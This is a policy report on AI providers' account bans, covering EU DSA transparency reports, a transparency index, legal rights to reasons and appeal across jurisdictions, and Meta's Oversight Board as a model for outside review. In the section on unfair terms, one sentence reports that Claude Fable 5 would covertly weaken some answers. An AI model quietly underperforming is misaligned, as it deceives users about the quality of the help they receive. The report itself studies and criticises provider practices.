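Security is a weak reason for withholding ban totals, because abusers learn almost nothing from the number of accounts a provider closed last spring. Anthropic has published its totals for two years.

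### The EU reports

Both companies publish more detail in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires transparency reports from the services it covers. They provide a written overview and put the counts in spreadsheets that follow a standard EU template. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), which uses the template, has separate tables for outside complaints about content, action against illegal content, action under the company's own terms, appeals and repeat offenders, automated tools, and staff.

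OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. It does not list the API, which many firms use to build their products. The data cover only EU users. OpenAI breaks down its enforcement by type of violation, method of detection and restriction applied. Anthropic's worldwide totals lack these three details, among others.

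Adding up the rows in OpenAI's report could greatly overstate how many people the company cut off. OpenAI includes warnings in the category for suspensions, so a high number of suspensions may mean that many people received only a warning. It also counts each action separately, so if it hides a piece of content and closes the account that posted it, the report shows two actions.

The decision times have a similar problem. OpenAI calculates a median for each narrow kind of violation, then reports the median of those medians for the broader category, regardless of how many cases each contains. If OpenAI handled 10,000 reports of one kind in a median of one hour, and five reports each of two other kinds in medians of 90 and 100 hours, the category's official median would be 90 hours, although almost everyone had a much faster decision. In other cases, the method would hide long waits. OpenAI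 also reports anything from one to 30 minutes as "0 hours", which is reasonable for a dangerous image but not very informative about a contested ban.

OpenAI's report for 2024 describes automation more clearly. Software tracked each account's history of violations, sent warnings and could end access after repeated misuse. Trained staff had "typically" reviewed the individual violations behind a termination, so a person had usually judged the conduct even if software closed the account. This partly answers a question that OpenAI's later statements leave open, but only for 2024, and "typically" could mean anything from just over half of violations to nearly all of them.

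According to the same report, a human agent reviewed appeals against terminations. That is hard to reconcile with the one-minute rejection a user described in November 2026, though OpenAI may have changed the process in between.

According to OpenAI's 2024 report, every action the company took on its own initiative that year was for a breach of its own terms, not because the content was illegal. Even a user whose conduct was plainly criminal would therefore be recorded as having broken a company rule. This spares OpenAI from having to decide what each country's law forbids, but it makes the reports less useful for checking how often the law required a cutoff.

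Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers even less: only May to December 2025, and only the aspects of Claude.ai that fall within the Act, which the overview does not list. Anthropic adds that the template does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. The data include both action against accounts and web addresses that an outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions, two measures that affect people very differently.

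Readers also cannot easily calculate a rate of bans per user from these reports, so even accurate enforcement figures do not show how likely an ordinary user is to lose access. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives average monthly users only for ChatGPT's search function, while the company's enforcement data also cover the rest of ChatGPT. On its EU contact page, Anthropic says only that its average number of monthly users for the six months to October 2025 was "well below" 45 million, the threshold for the Act's stricter rules.

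Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large platforms and search engines. It groups services by size, not by whether they run on AI, so it is a poor source for the number of Gemini customers Google has cut off.

The common template should help outsiders compare services. Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* combines the reports of 30 large services for the second half of 2025 into one searchable view. These reports were the first to follow the whole template, which asks for the precision and recall of automated detection. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the software catches. Properly measured, the precision of automated bans would show what share of them are wrong, which appeal totals cannot show. But if a company measures precision by having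 its own staff check cases while they can see the software's score, the software will look more accurate than it is.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to compare AI companies' openness more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an index that began in 2023, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to energy use. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies then had a chance to correct the record.

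Five indicators concern usage policies. A company earns one point each for disclosing who may use its model, which uses it permits or forbids, how it enforces the policy, statistics on that enforcement, and how its rules vary by region.

| Company | Overall score, out of 100 | Usage policy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 |
| Google | 41 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 |
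| xAI | 14 | 3 |

All 13 companies earned the points for permitted users and permitted uses. Meta scored only two points, which must be these, so it did not disclose how it enforced its rules or how often. OpenAI earned one of the other three, so it missed at least one of the two on enforcement. Only Anthropic scored all five.

A perfect score here does not require much, because the indicator for statistics measures only whether a company discloses them, not whether they are useful to a banned user. Anthropic would presumably keep its point if it kept publishing its three totals without ever explaining an eightfold rise.

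The index has also become less relevant to fair procedure. Earlier editions had indicators on whether a company justified its enforcement decisions and let users appeal. Wan and colleagues replaced these with the indicators on statistics and regional differences. A company could now stop accepting appeals without losing a point. The statistics are useful, but it would have been better to keep the indicators on reasons and appeals as well.

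Ten companies averaged 37 in 2023, and the best scored 54. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when several companies clarified how they enforced their usage policies, and fell to 41 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues made the 2025 test harder, with 55 entirely new indicators, and added several secretive companies. But companies had also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before.

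Wan and colleagues cite OpenAI's enforcement policy as one example of a company disclosing less. For GPT-4, OpenAI had described a mix of reviewers and software and a series of penalties from warnings to bans. For its later model o3, it said little more than that the model could refuse to use the image generator. OpenAI still explained its enforcement elsewhere, as its EU report for 2024 contained much of the same information and its April 2026 statement added more. But a customer who looked in the documents about the model would have found less than before.

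### A minimum set of figures

A provider can open its bans to scrutiny without publishing hundreds of tables. Six breakdowns would answer most of the questions about Anthropic's totals.

| Figure | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Ground | Whether bans mostly concern danger, fraud, location or commercial disputes |
| Automation | How many bans a person approved before they took effect |
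| Region | Whether users in some countries lose access or win appeals more often |
| Customer type | How many paying users, businesses and members of business accounts are affected |
| Time to decision | How long people wait for an appeal, including those still waiting |
| Reversals | How many bans the company undid, and whether an appeal or its own checks led to this |

The breakdowns are most useful in combination. If automated bans were often reversed but bans that a person approved rarely were, that would suggest that human review is worth the money. A provider that reversed most of its bans over competing products but few of its bans for fraud would need to explain the difference. Anthropic could also show whether the rise in 2026 consisted mainly of new free accounts that lasted a few hours. If it did, the 11.4 million figure would look much less alarming.

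Much of the reporting has already begun in Europe. OpenAI's EU report sorts its actions by violation and detection method and includes times and complaints, and Anthropic has filled in the same template for part of Claude.ai. Extending this to all users would require effort more than new methods. The template was not designed for AI providers, so they would need to add the type of customer and count warnings separately from suspensions.

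The provider should report how long the slowest appeals take as well as the median. If half of all appeals take less than a day but one in ten takes more than a month, the median alone doesn't show the delays most likely to put customers out of business. The provider should also count organisations and their members separately, so that a single ban on a firm with 70 staff appears as one business and 70 people.

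A few categories will contain very small numbers. If a provider bans two companies in Luxembourg for building competing products, publishing that figure could identify them. The provider can instead count such cases in the total for a larger region or a longer period.

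## Legal duties of notice, explanation and appeal

OpenAI's worldwide policy is that it "may" tell banned users why they were banned. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires many online services to give reasons and offer appeals, but the duties depend on the service's legal category. Chatbots don't fit those categories well, and different features of the same product can fall into different ones.

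### What the Digital Services Act gives a banned user

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to explain in their terms, in plain language, any restrictions on what users may submit and how they enforce those restrictions, including their use of software and human reviewers. Providers must also enforce the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights.

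Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at its users' request, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it suspends or terminates an account. The statement must set out the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to appeal, and the user must receive it by the time the restriction starts. As far as reasonably possible, it must also be precise enough for the user to contest the decision. The OpenAI email of December 2025 identified no rule, date or conversation, so it would fall well short of these requirements wherever Article 17 applies.

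Under Article 17, the company does not have to give a statement of reasons if it has no contact details for the user, if the content was deceptive bulk advertising, or if it acted on certain official orders. More importantly, the article covers only restrictions imposed because information the user provided was illegal or broke the company's terms. That may include losing an account over a malicious prompt, but probably not over an unpaid bill, a stolen card or the user's country of residence.

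The Act also requires an internal complaint system, but only from online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' information to the public. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not rely on software alone. If OpenAI rejected a detailed appeal within a minute, as a user reported in November 2026, it would struggle to show that it had met this standard.

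A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body under Article 21. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *How can I dispute a platform decision?* that users pay nothing or a nominal charge and can still go to court. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

Under Article 23, platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. They must consider the number and gravity of the violations, their share of the user's activity and the user's apparent intentions. Platforms must also stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, again after a warning. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also treat such complaints as a breach of contract, so a user could in principle lose an account by abusing the appeals process.

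Articles 15 and 24 require the transparency reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish in Europe. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, where anyone can search the text, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than ten million euros in turnover are generally exempt from the reporting and complaint duties, but small hosting companies must still give reasons.

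The recitals of the *Digital Services Act* provide that users can enforce it by complaining to the regulator in their own country and by seeking compensation when a breach causes damage. In most cases, the regulator where the company has its main establishment then takes over the complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve EU consumers through companies in Dublin, so a complaint made in Germany would probably end up in Ireland.

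### Whether a chatbot is a platform, a host or neither

EU legislators wrote the *Digital Services Act* for intermediaries, which carry or store what other people provide, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. The Act's duties depend on the type of service. According to its contents page, the rules on terms and basic reporting cover all intermediaries, while the duty to give reasons applies only to hosting services. The table shows how these categories might apply to a typical AI provider.

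| Part of the service | Likely category | Main rights of a banned user |
|---|---|---|
| Public store of custom chatbots, or a user forum | Online platform | Reasons, internal complaint, outside dispute body |
| Saved private chats and uploaded files | Possibly hosting | Reasons, if it counts as hosting |
| Web search | Search engine | Clear terms and proportionate enforcement |
| Answers delivered through an API | Possibly outside the Act | Mainly whatever the contract provides |

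The second row is the hardest. A user who saves two years of chats and uploads files to a project is using the service partly as storage, much like a cloud drive. The provider can reply that storage is incidental to generating answers, and that the answers come from its own model. But a ban usually concerns the user's prompts, which are plainly information the user provided.

A ban on a whole account is harder still to classify, because it closes both public and private features. The user could argue that losing access to a platform triggers Articles 17 and 20, whatever the cause. The company could answer that the articles cover only decisions about information on the part of the service the Act regulates. If the company is right, a user banned over a private chat would have fewer rights than one banned over a forum post, even though both lose their whole account.

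The companies have done little to settle this. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, like its EU report, does not list the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not specify which ones. The Italian edition of its moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, mentions additional appeal routes for the UK, Australia and Brazil, but none for the EU.

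Contacting OpenAI can be difficult too. Article 12 entitles users to a means of communication that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's official contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface, and it also offers a phone number with a North American toll-free prefix.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this classification.

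ChatGPT's search function passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users long ago. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed an average of 120.4 million, and it reports 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. It was legally unclear whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a functional reading, under which it is. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points to the Act's definition, which covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites".

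The designation leaves it unclear whether the Act covers most ordinary conversation. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should fall under the Act but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function anyway, as a system related to search.

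The search-engine designation changes much less for a banned user than it seems to. It adds duties concerning systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors, but does not itself give users the right to receive reasons or file an internal complaint. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's content, which could have shielded OpenAI from liability. That is a good reason to avoid the label, but the Act's complaint rights apply to platforms.

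The designation could still help indirectly, because it requires OpenAI to assess risks to fundamental rights, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Wrongful bans on a large scale could count as such a risk, because they cut people off from a major source of information. An auditor who took that view could ask OpenAI for its unpublished error rate.

### Thirty days' notice for business users

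The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 gives some firms better protection than consumers have. A provider must send a business a statement of reasons at least 30 days before ending its whole service to that business. For a suspension, the provider must send the reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. The business can then clarify the facts through an internal complaint process, and if the provider reverses its decision, it must restore access and data without undue delay. The provider can skip the 30 days' notice if the law requires a faster cutoff, if it has an imperative reason to terminate under national law, or if the business has repeatedly broken the terms.

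Few API customers can use these rights. The regulation covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as app stores and marketplaces. A firm that buys a model's output and sells its own product elsewhere is using the model as an input, not as a way to reach consumers. Windsurf, which lost most of its Claude capacity with less than five days' notice, would therefore have had a weak claim even in Europe. A developer who offers an app to consumers inside ChatGPT has a stronger claim.

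In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground. The proposal would keep some provisions, including the one on termination, until the end of 2032. The newer laws are a poor substitute for AI customers because the DSA has no 30-day rule and its own scope is uncertain.

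### Automated bans and personal data

Data protection law applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, but it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

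A ban that ends a paid contract or a freelancer's income may well count as significant, while losing a free account used for recipes probably does not. The company can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person must do more than click a button. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

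The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, which can include their chat history, normally within a month. If a decision was fully automated, they can ask for meaningful information about its logic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this requires the company to clearly explain the procedure it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, a court or regulator reviews it and decides how much the person may see. An AI provider worried about exposing its detection signals could use the same process.

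GDPR rights belong to individuals, so a company banned by a provider has no claim under the regulation, though its employees may. The Digital Omnibus would make Article 22 easier to satisfy by confirming that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### Unfair terms and the German Facebook rulings

EU consumer law can invalidate a term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested six AI services against this law, using terms archived in November 2025. Pairs of readers answered 59 questions about each service. All six services could suspend or terminate users for violations, but none gave clear criteria for how serious a violation had to be or which penalty would follow. Four (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) offered some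 form of human intervention in these decisions.

Pandit and colleagues concluded that many of the terms were potentially unfair, though only a court can confirm this. They were most definite about DeepSeek, whose terms applied Chinese law to users everywhere. They also noticed that Anthropic reserved the right to degrade a user's service but did not explain what that meant. Seven months later, the company disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would covertly weaken some answers.

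European consumers already get better terms than most others. OpenAI promises them that it will act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account and make reasonable efforts to warn them first so they can export their data, with exceptions for harm and legal bans. The European version of Anthropic's consumer terms, effective from September 2025, allows a cutoff without notice only for a material breach, a legal duty or a security need. In other cases, a subscriber gets 30 days' notice and a partial refund. In the same terms, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to explain why it removed third-party content, but does not promise the same for closing an account.

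German courts have gone furthest in requiring a hearing. On 29 July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice decided two cases in which Facebook had deleted posts about migrants and temporarily restricted the users' accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid lawful speech, but said Facebook had to tell users promptly when it deleted a post. Before blocking an account, Facebook had to tell the user that it intended to do so, give the reason, allow a reply and then decide again. Facebook's terms did not commit it to any of this, so the court held them invalid and ordered Facebook to restore the posts.

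These rulings are unusually powerful because Facebook lost over its defective procedure, and the court did not have to decide whether the posts broke its rules. The court allowed exceptions to the prior hearing only in narrow cases that the terms define. By that standard, a provider would find it hard to defend a term that lets it cut off anyone it believes has committed a material breach.

An AI provider would have two good replies. First, the court weighed Facebook's interests against its users' freedom of expression on a network central to public debate, and a private conversation with a chatbot has less to do with public debate. Second, the DSA has since harmonised much of this area, and it requires reasons by the time a restriction starts but does not require a hearing beforehand. A German user could answer that a paid subscription used for work deserves at least as much protection as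 a free social media account.

### The United Kingdom and Italy

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly aims to make services remove dangerous content, but it also gives some protection to people who lose access. It covers search services and services where users share content with each other, and private chat with a model again does not fit neatly into either category. Sharing services must give users a way to complain if they are banned over supposedly illegal content. The largest sharing services must also have systems designed to ensure that they ban users only as their own terms allow.

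OpenAI lets UK users complain about a ban and about the use of detection software in ways that its terms do not allow. In its European terms, OpenAI tells UK residents that they may be able to sue for breach of contract if it breaks those terms when acting against their account. Such a claim helps a user only as far as the terms limit what OpenAI can do. British consumers can also challenge unfair terms. UK data law still gives people a right to human intervention in significant automated decisions, although Parliament relaxed the rules in 2025.

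OpenAI sets a 60-day deadline for age checks in Italy. The deadline follows a 2023 order from the Italian data protection authority, which told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT had no age verification. Unlike most banned users, those who face the deadline know in advance why they could lose access and how to keep it.

### Contracts, arbitration and free speech in the United States

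American users depend much more on what the company has promised them. Under OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, a user with a complaint must first try an informal process. If that doesn't resolve the dispute within 60 days, either side can start arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case, unless the user has opted out. For someone who has lost a 20-dollar subscription, the wait alone is a good reason to give up. An arbitrator would at least come from outside the company, but would normally decide only whether OpenAI had broken the contract.

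Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is another obstacle. It protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's information, and separately protects good-faith decisions to restrict objectionable material. Courts have often applied it to account bans. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court relied on it to reject a banned journalist's claims against Twitter, including one for breach of contract.

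The extent of Section 230's protection for AI providers is less clear. A prompt is the user's information, but a chatbot does not publish it to anyone, and the provider's own model writes the reply. Courts have also let some contract claims proceed when they allege that a company broke a specific promise, as the federal appeals court in California did in *Calise v. Meta* (2024). This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to promise as little as possible. For example, a provider can avoid some lawsuits by saying that it "may" explain bans rather than that it "will" explain every one.

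Legislators could require explanations, but the First Amendment limits such requirements. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted content moderation by large social media companies and required them to explain individual decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. Justice Kagan's opinion treated the selection of posts for a feed as protected expression. The Court neither upheld nor ruled out a duty to explain, leaving the lower courts to consider whether the explanation requirements unduly burdened that expression.

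A duty to explain a chatbot ban might be easier to defend than a duty to explain the removal of a social media post. A social network that removes a post is deciding what its readers will see, whereas an AI provider that closes a private account is refusing a customer. The provider could respond that its model's answers are its own speech, and that it should not have to speak to everyone. Justice Barrett suggested in her concurrence that if a company leaves moderation to an AI tool, its decisions may be less closely connected to the free speech of human beings. Fully automated bans could therefore have less constitutional protection than those a person has approved.

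### The comparison with debanking

The closest American debate is about "debanking", the closure of bank accounts for political or reputational reasons. An August 2025 executive order directed bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to pressure banks, and called for decisions based on individual, objective assessments of risk. The Fair Access to Banking Act, reintroduced in Congress that year, would penalise large banks that refuse lawful customers without such an assessment. Anthropic bans conduct that exposes it to "reputational harms", which is the sort of ground for refusing service that these measures target.

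In the UK, a provider that wants to end an open-ended contract for a payment account opened on or after 28 April 2026 must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions that include suspected crime. A similar rule would be practical for AI providers' business customers, since it would leave providers free to choose their customers but give those customers time to move.

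Banks are an imperfect comparison because they need a licence, benefit from public guarantees and provide a service people can hardly live without. The comparison fits best where a firm's product depends on one model.

American legislation on access to AI has so far taken a different direction. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state's power to restrict people's lawful use of computing resources, including for AI, but gives customers no claim against a provider.

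### The same wrongful ban in Berlin, London and Austin

Suppose that OpenAI bans a freelance developer for creating malware, after its software misreads a security test she wrote for a client. She pays for ChatGPT in her own name and uses it mainly for work. She also has an API key on which a client's product runs, and the ban disables both. (The case is invented.)

| | Berlin | London | Austin, Texas |
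|---|---|---|---|
| Company behind her ChatGPT account | OpenAI Ireland | OpenAI OpCo, in the US | OpenAI OpCo, in the US |
| Disputes over private use | German law and courts | English law and courts | Arbitration, unless she opted out |
| Disputes over business use of ChatGPT | California law, San Francisco courts | California law, San Francisco courts | Arbitration, unless she opted out |
| Legal right to reasons | Arguable under the DSA | Limited | None generally |
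| Human review of an automated ban | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes, if the effect is significant | No general right |

In Berlin, she should start with OpenAI's appeal form, and in the same message ask for a statement of reasons, human review and a copy of her data. If OpenAI ignores her, she can complain to the German regulators. Because she uses the account for work, a business addendum to the European terms overrides the local-court clause and sends commercial disputes to San Francisco. She can still sue over her personal data in Germany, because the GDPR lets people bring those claims in the country where they live, whatever they used the account for. A German judge could order OpenAI to comply with her data rights, but a claim to restore the account would be harder to win.

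In London, she can make a similar request under similar data rights. She can complain under the Online Safety Act if the ban rests on supposedly illegal content on a part of ChatGPT that the Act covers, but it may not cover a private coding session. If she had used ChatGPT mainly for private purposes, she could bring a small claim in her local court. Because she did not, OpenAI will cite the same addendum.

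In Austin, she can appeal, wait out the 60 days and go to arbitration. The Texas law on explaining moderation decisions does not help her because it covers social media platforms, whose main purpose is to let users post to one another. The state's privacy law gives residents a right to a copy of their data only when they act in a private or household capacity. Texas's strong statute against deceptive trade practices protects small businesses as well as consumers. She could try to use it if OpenAI had promised a human review that never took place, though OpenAI would probably argue that California law applies.

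Losing the API key is her worst problem in all three cities. OpenAI supplies it under separate business terms. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* names the Irish company as the contracting party for business customers in the European Economic Area and the American one for those in London and Austin. Contracting with the Irish company would not give her consumer rights, though. The 30-day rule for platforms probably does not apply, and getting a copy of her personal data will not restart her client's product. Unless her contract gives her a notice period or a faster review, she may have to move the product to another model before any regulator, court or arbitrator has read her complaint.

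## Review by bodies outside the company

A freelance developer who loses her API key cannot wait for a court to rule, but she might be able to wait a week for a decision from an outsider who can see the file. Friendly suggested this kind of appeal, to a private and impartial individual. Four forms of outside review now exist or have serious backing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that reviews its moderation. The European Union certifies bodies that settle disputes between users and online platforms. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company. A group of AI researchers has proposed independent review for researchers whose accounts a provider suspends. None of the four has become a regular way for ordinary customers of AI providers to appeal.

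| | Oversight Board | EU dispute bodies | Embedded evaluators | Researcher safe harbour (a proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Users, over posts; Meta, over posts and now accounts | Users of online platforms | Nobody; evaluators work within an agreed scope | A suspended researcher |
| What the reviewer sees | Meta's files and answers, plus public comments | Whatever the platform sends, often nothing in account cases | Internal models, systems and staff, within limits | Depends on the design |
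| Whether the result binds | Rulings do, recommendations don't | No | No | Only if the company promises it |
| Who pays | Meta | Mainly the platforms | Differs by evaluator | Not settled |
| How long it takes | Months, with a faster track for emergencies | Normally up to 90 days | Continuous | Not settled |

### The Santa Clara Principles

Many of the demands behind these models appeared together in 2018, when a group of academics and civil society organisations published the *Santa Clara Principles*. The *Principles* asked companies that moderate content to publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend. Companies should also tell each user which rule they applied, in a form the user can still read after losing the account. Users should be able to appeal to a person or panel that had no part in the first decision, add information, and receive reasons for the result.

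The Santa Clara Principles say that independent external review might become important in the long term. A longer edition in 2021 also asked companies to disclose how governments and automated tools influence their decisions. Google, Facebook and other large companies endorsed the original principles, but the principles set no penalty for companies that ignore them. The EU's Digital Services Act later made several of these demands compulsory for the services it covers.

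### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. Kenji Yoshino, one of its 20 members, told Lawfare that it tests Meta's decisions first against the company's own standards, which he compared to statutes, and then against international human rights law. People who have used up Meta's own appeals over a post can ask the Board to take their case, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Oversight Board (2024) describes its rulings as binding unless carrying them out could break the law.

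Users could appeal to the Oversight Board over the loss of a single post, but not over the loss of a whole account. Meta eventually referred an account ban to the Board as a pilot, and the Board ruled on it on 4 June 2026 in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

In 2025 Meta permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third abused her with a sexual slur. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who had the account reviewed twice. In the first review, Meta removed only the post with the slur. In the second, it found the threats and closed the account, which was already close to an automatic ban for repeated violations. By then Meta had barred the account from live broadcasting ten times.

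The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts that Meta had referred. But it found a good deal wrong with the way Meta handles accounts:

- Meta did not review two clear threats promptly, and a victim without friends at the company would have had no recourse.
- The delay was also unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner.
- Meta explains its penalties on several pages that are hard to find and contradict one another. On one page, a 30-day restriction follows five strikes, and on another it follows ten.
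- Meta does not publish all the restrictions it can place on Instagram accounts.
- Reviewers have no clear framework for deciding when a violation is "egregious" enough for an immediate ban.
- Meta has no penalty between an immediate ban and the ordinary strikes. On Instagram, the only temporary penalty is a bar on live broadcasting, which many people never use.

For violations in ordinary posts, the Board suggested putting an account in read-only mode for a set period. An AI provider could similarly let a suspended user read and export old conversations but not send new prompts.

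More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who denied Meta's accusation that they had posted child sexual exploitation material. Others came from people who had lost accounts after a stranger took them over. Users described appeals that failed within moments, and some had opened new accounts just to buy Meta's paid support, then lost those too. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal and did not investigate them individually. However, they closely resemble the November complaints about OpenAI, and they came independently from people in many countries.

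### What the Board asked of other companies

The Board set out principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. It said companies should publish the thresholds for each penalty and explain which violations lead to an immediate ban. Banned users should keep access to a dashboard with the reasons for the decision, their past violations and the status of any appeal. They should also learn whether a government asked for the review and whether software made the decision.

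The Board wanted users to be able to give written reasons when they appeal. It pointed out that an appeal achieves nothing if the company runs the same facts through the same automated process again. It asked companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

The Board also wanted companies to report how many accounts they close under each immediate-ban rule and how many they close for accumulated strikes. It wanted separate counts of accounts closed after a government request and accounts referred to the police, with the figures broken down by region and language. Anthropic's totals are worldwide, so they would not provide that breakdown.

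One of the principles could hurt innocent users. The Board wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. After Tumbler Ridge, there is a clear case for AI companies to do this with each other, but a company that receives a warning may act on it without seeing the original conversation. If one provider mistook a novelist for a killer, the novelist could lose access to all of them and would have to find out which company made the mistake.

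### How much the pilot proves

Michael McConnell, a Board member and former federal judge, called the case the first in which the Board could "peek behind the curtain". His article *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* describes "a constant drumbeat" of complaints from people who cannot see why they lost their accounts. He credits Meta with a new support assistant that should make it easier to find the reason for a removal and follow an appeal. The digital rights group SMEX also thought the ruling was of interest mainly for what the Board wrote about transparency and appeals, not for the case itself.

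The pilot has two weaknesses as a model for AI providers. First, Meta chose the case, a ban that almost anyone would defend. A company that controls which bans its reviewer sees has little reason to send the embarrassing ones. Second, the Board heard from the journalist but received no statement from the banned man. The result was probably right, but participation by the accused is near the top of Friendly's list.

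The Board's review is also slow. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) shows that the Board selected the case on 20 January, so the ruling came 135 days after selection, and even longer after the ban. One man who wrote to the Board had lost his Facebook account around the day it selected the case, and he could only comment on someone else's ban. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a faster track for exceptional situations with urgent consequences, but a small business that has lost its account would probably not qualify.

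### Compliance, caseload and money

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases, but the Board decides only a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The Board's wider influence depends on its recommendations, which Meta must answer but can reject.

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board reports on its home page that Meta has implemented or begun to implement 60 per cent of its recommendations, and has said elsewhere that Meta agreed to at least some changes in response to 75 per cent. Of the 30 enforcement recommendations in Meta's appendix to the report, the company listed seven as complete, 13 as in progress and nine as long term, and planned no further updates on the remaining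 one.

Some of these changes helped users directly. After advice from the Board, Meta gave more specific notices to people whose posts it removed because a government reported them as illegal. Over a year, the share of these users who got a notice rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. Meta says it now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts under local law. An AI provider could make a similar change without new technology.

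The Board has much less influence over Meta's strategy. Meta did not consult the Board when it changed its rules on fact-checking and moderation in January 2025. A coalition with more than 250 members then called on the Board to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board itself admitted to frustrations after five years of work, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

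Meta also controls the Oversight Board's funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for the next two years and might stop paying after 2028. The Board has publicly thanked Meta for additional funding. It depends on the goodwill of the company it reviews, which is the kind of dependence Pettit describes, although its members may well judge each case without thinking about the budget. A provider could reduce its reviewer's dependence by paying several years' costs into a fund from which it cannot withdraw money, or by sharing the costs with its competitors.

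### The Board's appeal to AI companies

The Oversight Board has begun to offer itself as an example to AI companies. On 1 October 2026 it published an open letter to the people who build AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The letter opens with the warnings that AI developers have given policymakers and the public for years. As its title suggests, the Board accepts that AI needs independent oversight and wants the debate to turn to how to design it.

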